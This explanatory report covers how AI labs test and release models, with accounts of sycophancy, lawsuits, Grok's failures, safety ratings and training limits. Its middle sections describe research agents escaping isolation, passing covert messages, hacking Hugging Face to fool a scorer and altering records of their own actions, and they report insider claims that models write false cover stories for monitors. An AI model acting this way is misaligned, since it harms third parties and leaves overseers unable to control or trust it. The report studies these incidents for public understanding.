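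If the public then has a billion conversations a day with the chatbot, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures a day. The real number might be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 300,000.

| Test conversations without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
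| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

People who favour early release can cite this result because no lab can carefully check three billion test conversations, so some rare failures will appear only in public use, however long the lab waits. Critics can also cite it, because it shows how little a lab can conclude from a clean test. A lab that launches to everyone after 10,000 good test conversations exposes its users to a risk of 300,000 failures a day.

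The calculation also favours the lab by assuming that the test conversations resemble real ones and that someone would recognise a failure. If testers ask single questions and problems appear after weeks of conversation, a million tests without a failure may prove almost nothing.

A lab can learn from real use without releasing a chatbot to everyone. If it first opened the chatbot to a small group who had 100,000 conversations, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce about 30 failures, enough for staff to notice if they knew what to look for. In 2026, a few OpenAI staff were using a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) cites this episode as support for iterative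 deployment. The episode supports a small first release more than a large one, because OpenAI found the failures without involving the public.

### ChatGPT, Bing and the call for a pause

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview", and over a million people signed up within five days. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red". In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, to its search engine Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly admitted that he wanted the launch to put pressure on Google, telling The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

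Within days, Bing's chatbot had threatened some users. In a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft explained that long sessions could confuse the model, and limited users to five questions per session. Testers might easily have missed this fault, since few people would expect to chat with a search engine for two hours. But as Gary Marcus pointed out, a user had complained about the chatbot's hostile replies on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, during an earlier trial. If Microsoft's staff had read the complaint, they could have investigated before the launch.

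In an open letter that March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It criticised an "out-of-control race" to develop and deploy them. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk. No leading lab announced a pause, and Musk unveiled his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

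### The update that flattered users

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, into about a week and had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. GPT-4o became notorious for a different fault, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with and flatter users.

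This tendency became much worse in an update the following April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's answers during training using several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and that training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

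Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users', and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process didn't test for it. The company launched the update on the strength of the good results, despite its testers' impressions, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

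OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

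Running the same tests for another month probably wouldn't have helped. None of them measured sycophancy, which improved the model's A/B test results because users enjoyed it. If OpenAI had spent a few days finding out what had bothered the expert testers, it might not have launched the model. OpenAI was hasty in that sense, although it had completed its normal checks.

Iterative deployment worked fairly well once the update was out. The company noticed the fault within days, reversed the update and explained what happened. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future launches over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good.

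### The lawsuits over deaths

The worst version of GPT-4o was available for only a few days, but the lawsuits against OpenAI mostly describe months of conversations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the flattering update. That August, his parents' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), filed what it calls the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. His parents allege that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies the allegations. In a reply quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm.

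In similar later suits, plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, according to the petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). They blame its sycophancy, its humanlike manner and a memory that stores intimate details about the user. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight suits in the petition concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

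On February 3, 2026, the court approved handling twelve suits together and paused them until a judge took over the group. Tech Justice Law, a legal organisation which represents several of the plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that California's Judicial Council has since ordered the cases to proceed together in San Francisco. That order does not decide whether the allegations are true.

On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI has failed to stop a separate suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

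OpenAI disputes the legal basis of some claims as well as the facts. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that the company asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT isn't a product. If a court agrees, it will be harder for plaintiffs to use product liability law, which can hold a company responsible for a defective design even if it wasn't careless.

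On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that Florida had sued in June. The eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading users about its safety testing and weakening safeguards to raise revenue, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. They want courts to order OpenAI to change how ChatGPT treats young users, pay penalties and give up some of its profits. Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) stresses that no court has established the allegations. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for teenagers, including a teen version of ChatGPT launched in August, but that no system can be perfect.

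The number of lawsuits can't show how often ChatGPT contributes to a death, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would die by suicide whatever it wrote. A chat log doesn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot's replies. Still, even rare mistakes in conversations with suicidal users would affect many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

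### Which of these harms could tests have found?

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows longer. Microsoft had given much the same explanation for Bing's behaviour two years earlier, so this kind of failure was already known when GPT-4o came out. Testers don't need months to look for it, because they can give a model a long transcript of a person in distress and see how it continues.

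The effects of months of daily conversation on a lonely or delusional person are harder to test before release, because an experiment can't reproduce them quickly and deliberately exposing vulnerable people to the risk would be unethical. For this harm, a cautious lab would have to start with a small release, watch for dependence and follow up with the users. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance by 2025, but the company hadn't made their work part of its launch process.

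Some plaintiffs blame a chatbot's rules rather than inadequate testing. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day schedule for stopping her medication and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors. She died on February 12, 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid reproducing copyrighted text, even if a user asks for it, but give less weight to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The family's lawyers argue that medication advice deserved an equally firm limit. If they are right, longer testing alone wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

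### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested. Some preferred the older model's style, while others said they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days the company restored it for paying customers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model for good. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though given ChatGPT's size, that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed the model on February 13, the day after Wan's death.

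Users' attachment is evidence that an abrupt withdrawal can hurt people, and OpenAI was also hasty when it first withdrew GPT-4o with almost no warning. But attachment doesn't show that the model was good for them, since plaintiffs blame the same warm and agreeable manner for drawing people into dependence. Restoring the model also prolonged whatever risk it posed. The conversations about medication that Wan's parents describe took place after OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. A notice period with help for attached users and a firm end date would have handled both problems better than removing the model overnight and then reversing the decision.

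### Grok's failures and the regulators

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people publicly on Musk's social network, X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and Poland's government said it would report xAI to the European Commission. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the outburst.

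Around the end of 2025, users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in very little clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot in January 2026. Ofcom (the UK's communications regulator), California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations that month. X first limited the feature to paying customers, then said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

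xAI could have found both failures in an afternoon of testing, and public use taught it very little more about the danger. A tester could have shown the July update a few extremist posts and read the replies. By late 2025 fake sexual images were among the best-documented harms of image models, so xAI should have tried requesting them before it launched an editing tool. Either it skipped that obvious test or it launched the tool knowing what people could do with it.

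### Are labs testing for less time?

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, down from months. Some testers had been given six months for GPT-4, and one said they had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

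Automation can repeat known tests in hours, so a shorter schedule doesn't always mean less testing. It answers the GPT-4 tester's point less well, because some abilities appear only when a skilled person keeps trying new approaches, and software that repeats known tests won't find them. A longer test period would help most with finding these abilities. The *Financial Times* relied mainly on unnamed sources, though, and nobody has published a record of testing times that would show whether the whole industry has sped up. Labs sometimes hold models back, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

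### How outside experts grade the labs

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the 2023 pause letter, now publishes a regular rating of AI companies' safety practices. For the latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), FLI staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about from A to F, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six results.

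| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- | F |
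| Mistral | Not rated | F | F | F | F |

"Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. According to the index, xAI has no procedure that connects a worrying test result to the decision to release a model, so a tester could find a danger and the company would not be obliged to delay the release.

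FLI also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the labs' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The conditions about competitors are also the best evidence in the index that competition affects release decisions, because the companies wrote them.

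The grades are less reliable. FLI can't verify what companies report and acknowledges that it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. It also campaigns for slower AI development, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists agree it is safe. A company may therefore lose marks for disagreeing with FLI about policy, however well it tests its chatbot. None of the 37 indicators directly measures how long a company tests a model before launch.

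A company's grade is also a poor guide to how any one of its models behaves. The safety start-up Gray Swan has published tests of individual models, including one for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 did it 50.9%, roughly in line with their companies' grades. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, from third-placed Google DeepMind, did it 62.8% of the time.

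## Does keeping a model inside the company make it safe?

A lab that isn't sure it has tested a model enough can keep the model to itself. This prevents many of the harms that follow public launches. A criminal can't ask an unreleased chatbot for help with an attack, and a lonely teenager can't become dependent on it. Nobody outside the company can download the weights and strip out the safeguards.

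A company that keeps a model internal still trains it, and usually tests and uses it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

An agent, which is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, can do damage during a test or while it works for staff, even if the company never sells it. Thieves can also steal weights that a company never meant to publish. Keeping a model internal may lower that risk a little, because fewer servers need a copy, but thieves could still steal one of those copies.

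Staff can also use an unreleased model to build its successor before anyone outside the company has examined either, and cancelling a product launch does nothing to slow this work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. He thought AI might produce an "avalanche" of advances in the first stage of training as soon as 2027, and doubted that safety research would keep up.

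The public knows less and less about what the best models can do. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that two communities that develop proof-checking software said they had verified it. Outsiders could check the proof but not how the model behaves on other tasks.

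### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which analysed their traces with an open model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible for the attack. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use because it wanted to measure how well they could hack.

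The test, ExploitGym, consisted of 898 tasks in which a model had to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions. They began leaving messages for one another on a service that many of the company's test systems shared. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

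OpenAI asked two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the week from July 7 to July 13. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning about what to do next. They identified 70,000 messages and 1,200 agents that had used the message board, and found that 700 of those agents went on to join the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

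The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, though many news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it, which the agents had confirmed within hours of finding one another. The agents' reasoning showed concern that the scorer would reject answers obtained this way. Some agents also altered the records of their own actions.

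All this effort didn't even help the agents cheat. They had read a public description of the test, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how a model had found its answer.

Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that its instructions didn't cover running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and it paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI concluded that agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. An agent with a badly chosen goal and enough skill can break into another company's servers even if it isn't trying to cause harm.

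### Two months of warnings

OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack peaked.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent left the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashed the shared service, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
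| July 8 | OpenAI had rebuilt the service, and the agents had set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face peaked |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and said so publicly |

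The people who led the response on July 5 didn't know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen some of it in May. They closed one route, which also wiped the message board, and then let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs the company missed or didn't act on.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI made this judgement itself, after the incident, and detecting an attack doesn't guarantee stopping it. If OpenAI is right, the public version of a model can be monitored more closely than the internal one, and in that respect the unreleased model was more dangerous.

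The agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A human intruder with the same access could easily have looked for valuable files, so a lab that can't contain its agents should also worry about theft.

The attack shows that a model can harm another company before any customer has used it, although the setting was unusual. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, given them tasks that may have been impossible, and let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. An agent tidying spreadsheets would have much less reason to attack anyone. As Forlini pointed out, OpenAI also didn't publish the prompt, so readers can't tell how clearly it told the agents to stay inside the test.

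### Further incidents

Other cases suggest that the attack was not a freak accident. PBS reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its models hacked three organisations. According to Anadolu Agency, this happened during wrongly configured tests, and the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one. Anthropic also supplied the first two models to customers, which suggests that the conditions of a test can matter more than whether customers can use the model.

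ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that became public after the July attack. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally.

Four days later, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its isolation. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

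OpenAI has since disconnected its training environments for frontier models from the live internet and built a "Control Room" that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. It also monitors every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The monitoring is the more important change, because someone has to notice a problem before they can give the stop instruction. In July, nobody gave it for days because nobody had noticed the attack.

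Isolation also becomes less useful once a model leaves testing and staff start using it for work. OpenAI's staff can let internally deployed models use more of the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages. A model that can't reach any of these would be little help, so the company then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on people or software monitoring it.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

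In late September 2026, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In OpenAI's tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The company was also concerned about how the model reported back to users.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by staying in scope. He took it to mean that a goal doesn't give a system permission to do whatever might help achieve it. He also warned that training a model until it passes the tests it failed may leave the cause of the failures in place, and he wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

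Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he acknowledged that OpenAI's information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. His research had found that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict, as the agents in July had done.

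Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see". He asked for enforceable rules led by governments.

OpenAI later described the decision as a delay to give it more time to meet its safety criteria. The delay applied to one model, and Exame stresses that there was no general suspension of releases. On November 17, seven weeks after the news broke, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use, and on November 23 it began adding a version of Sol to ChatGPT. Gray Swan measured a low rate of reward hacking in GPT-6.2 Astra, which is encouraging, but reward hacking is only related to the fault that held back GPT-6.1.

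### What the insiders told Axios

On November 24, Axios published a report headlined "AI employees sound alarm: models too powerful to ever release". More than two dozen unnamed sources who knew about debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that these models had become difficult or even impossible to control in tests.

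The sources gave two main reasons. Models trained by trial and error had become better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by getting past safety guardrails. The most advanced models also sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The second claim is especially worrying because METR and Redwood had relied on the agents' reasoning to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. If later models write misleading reasoning, investigators will lose some of their best evidence.

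The headline was stronger than what the sources said. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first or no longer understood the danger. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

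Mills published no test results, didn't name the models described as uncontrollable, and didn't say how often they hid their reasoning. Two dozen people are also too few to show what most of the staff at two large companies think. Pachocki's essay offers some support, since he expects today's main methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well as models improve. But this is a forecast of a general trend and doesn't measure the models the sources described.

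One option under discussion was to keep the best models inside the companies and sell only scientific or business products that use them. This would stop the public from giving the models dangerous instructions directly. It would also mean that only the labs had full use of the most capable systems. Business Today reports that researchers have warned that internal testing and use would still be risky.

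### The suspicion of self-promotion

*模型太强而不敢发布* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, reported the view that AI companies' warnings were a familiar kind of boastful marketing. It argued that labs would regain more public trust by making their research transparent than by issuing repeated warnings.

An opinion piece in The Daily Wire questioned the credibility of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September to warn that AI could kill everyone. It pointed out that he had been there for five months at most, but it also said he had spent about three years at OpenAI before that, so he was hardly new to the field. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would lose chip sales if the labs shut down, called the fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, though he also said that labs should shut down if their models proved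 unsafe.

Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that senior people expressed fear in private but softened their language in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post at length. Readers can't verify private conversations, but someone who has just resigned gains less from promoting the company than its executives do.

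The suspicion fits the November report better than it fits the July attack. In November, unnamed employees described unnamed models, and calling a product too clever to control also implies that it is very clever. In July, another company discovered the damage first, and OpenAI had to admit that it had missed it. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the morning of the Axios report, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, but this is weak evidence either way because other news could have caused the fall.

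### Limits on training

If the danger begins during training, a rule about releases comes too late. Several proposals would therefore require developers to stop or justify their work before release.

On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document their safety before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. The ideal would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind other dangerous industries use. OpenAI conceded that it can't yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

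A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes leaders who want governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone. In a September essay, Dario Amodei asked for common safety standards and a limit on the pace of development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Employees addressed the same subject in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

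Pachocki's proposal of November 22 was the most specific. He suggested that labs agree on a level of capability they won't exceed until they can understand and monitor their models better, for example with a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. He proposed measuring capability by log-perplexity, among other things.

A language model gives a probability to each token that might come next in a text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower number means better prediction. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, *e* raised to minus the log-perplexity is the typical probability the model gave to the right token.

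| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown new abilities |

These differences look small, but Pachocki argues that major abilities have appeared after small improvements, and that nobody knew beforehand which to expect. Tests of particular skills can miss an ability that nobody has thought to test.

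Log-perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models have a total log-loss of 80 on the same passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their log-perplexities would be 0.80 and 0.62, so the second would appear much closer to a limit of 0.60. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the labs would also need to test on the same text. OpenAI calculated its figures on internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

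A more serious limitation, which Pachocki admits, is that log-perplexity misses improvements from later training and from reasoning before an answer. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents increased during a run of reinforcement learning. A limit based only on log-perplexity wouldn't have caught this, but a safety case for the run might have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers log-perplexity a good candidate for use alongside other measures. He quotes a METR employee who thought using it was much better than limiting computing power alone, because labs are learning to get more from the same amount of computing power.

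No lab has promised to stop at a particular value. Politicians have proposed much harsher limits, including Senator Bernie Sanders' plan for 20-year prison terms for anyone who develops superintelligence.

### Rules that apply before a release

Critics also want companies to give notice when they start using a powerful model internally. The rule would have to cover models that customers already use. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack after OpenAI had given it to outside partners, so it would count as internally deployed under the wider definition that Charnock and colleagues prefer, but not under Kwon and Casper's. A useful notice would state what the model may access, which safeguards are off and who is watching it. Outsiders would still need a way to verify this information. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry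 it won't be enough* (2026) say the assessors OpenAI admitted in November have too little access to do so.

Few laws apply directly to a model that nobody outside the company can use. Under California's SB 53, only the state sees a developer's assessments of the risks from internal use. New York's deadline for reporting serious incidents, once it takes effect, won't help while a company doesn't know what its agents have done.

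Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) pointed out in April that the federal government required no transparency from AI companies. The voluntary review under the June executive order happens before a company shares a model with outside partners, so a company that plans to keep its model internal may have nothing to submit.

General laws still apply when someone gets hurt. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The courts haven't yet ruled on that claim. Even if the state wins, such a lawsuit comes after the damage, and Hugging Face had to find the intruders by itself in July.

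## Who makes which objection, and what do they fear?

Hugging Face has had two kinds of problem with AI labs. OpenAI's agents attacked it, and then Anthropic's filters blocked its investigation. Most critics have experienced only one kind, and their objections tend to reflect it.

Nobody has counted how common each view is within each group, so the table gives one complaint that each group's members have often made in public, with an example.

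| Audience | Usual objection | Harm feared | Remedy sought | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday users | Too restrictive | Losing a familiar tool or companion | Notice, and continued access to old models | Protests when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in 2025 |
| Software developers | Too restrictive | Weakened answers and dependence on one supplier | Fewer limits, or open weights | Willison's call for Anthropic to stop limiting work on AI models |
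| Academic researchers | Too secret | Claims that nobody can check | Access to data, weights and test details | Narayanan and Kapoor's attempt to check GPT-4's exam scores |
| Security defenders | Too restrictive | Intruders gaining time while filters block the response | Verified accounts, or a model on their own machines | Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 |
| Safety advocates | Too hasty | Loss of control over AI, or mass-casualty weapons | Tests before release and limits on training | The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause |
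| Civil-liberties groups | Too secret | Powerful institutions having technology that others can't examine | Access for independent researchers | EFF's criticism of the GPT-2 release |
| Rival companies | Too restrictive | Losing customers to a competitor's product or to rules that favour it | Broad access and open competition | Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing" |
| Lab employees | Too hasty, even inside the company | Models that the company can't control | Slower training and common limits | Coxon's resignation from Anthropic |
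| US government | Too open | Adversaries and criminals using American models | Early access, and a say over who else gets a model | The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Governments elsewhere | Too restrictive | Dependence on decisions in Washington | Reliable access, or models they can run themselves | European officials' frustration over Mythos 5 |

### Disagreement within the groups

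Some everyday users campaigned for GPT-4o's return, while several bereaved families are suing OpenAI over how the chatbot interacted with their relatives. Some programmers want the strongest bug-finding tools available, but overloaded volunteers asked Anthropic to send its bug reports more slowly. A source at a cybersecurity start-up supported the strict filters that other people in cyber defense complained about.

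Academics who want to inspect models don't always want companies to release them. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra but wanted a fuller explanation. Civil-liberties advocates also differ over release. EFF wanted academics to have the full GPT-2, whereas Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that Google might have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing its tests.

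Among safety advocates, the Future of Life Institute wants a ban on superintelligence, and Miles Brundage complained that OpenAI required too much proof of danger before delaying a model. The lab employees who spoke to Axios in November disagreed about whether training should stop. Rival companies split over the open-weights letter.

The American government has also been divided. The Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June, while members of the House wanted more trusted defenders to have access. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path?*, the United States is trying to keep its lead through control, while China is trying to get its technology widely adopted. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says a growing number of governments support open source. But Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. British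 lawmakers wanted Google to publish its safety reports sooner.

### How fast do people want AI to move?

Pollsters have asked Americans about the speed of AI development more often than about any other part of the dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers one by Reuters and Ipsos, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* covers one by Quinnipiac University. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports an earlier poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours caution.

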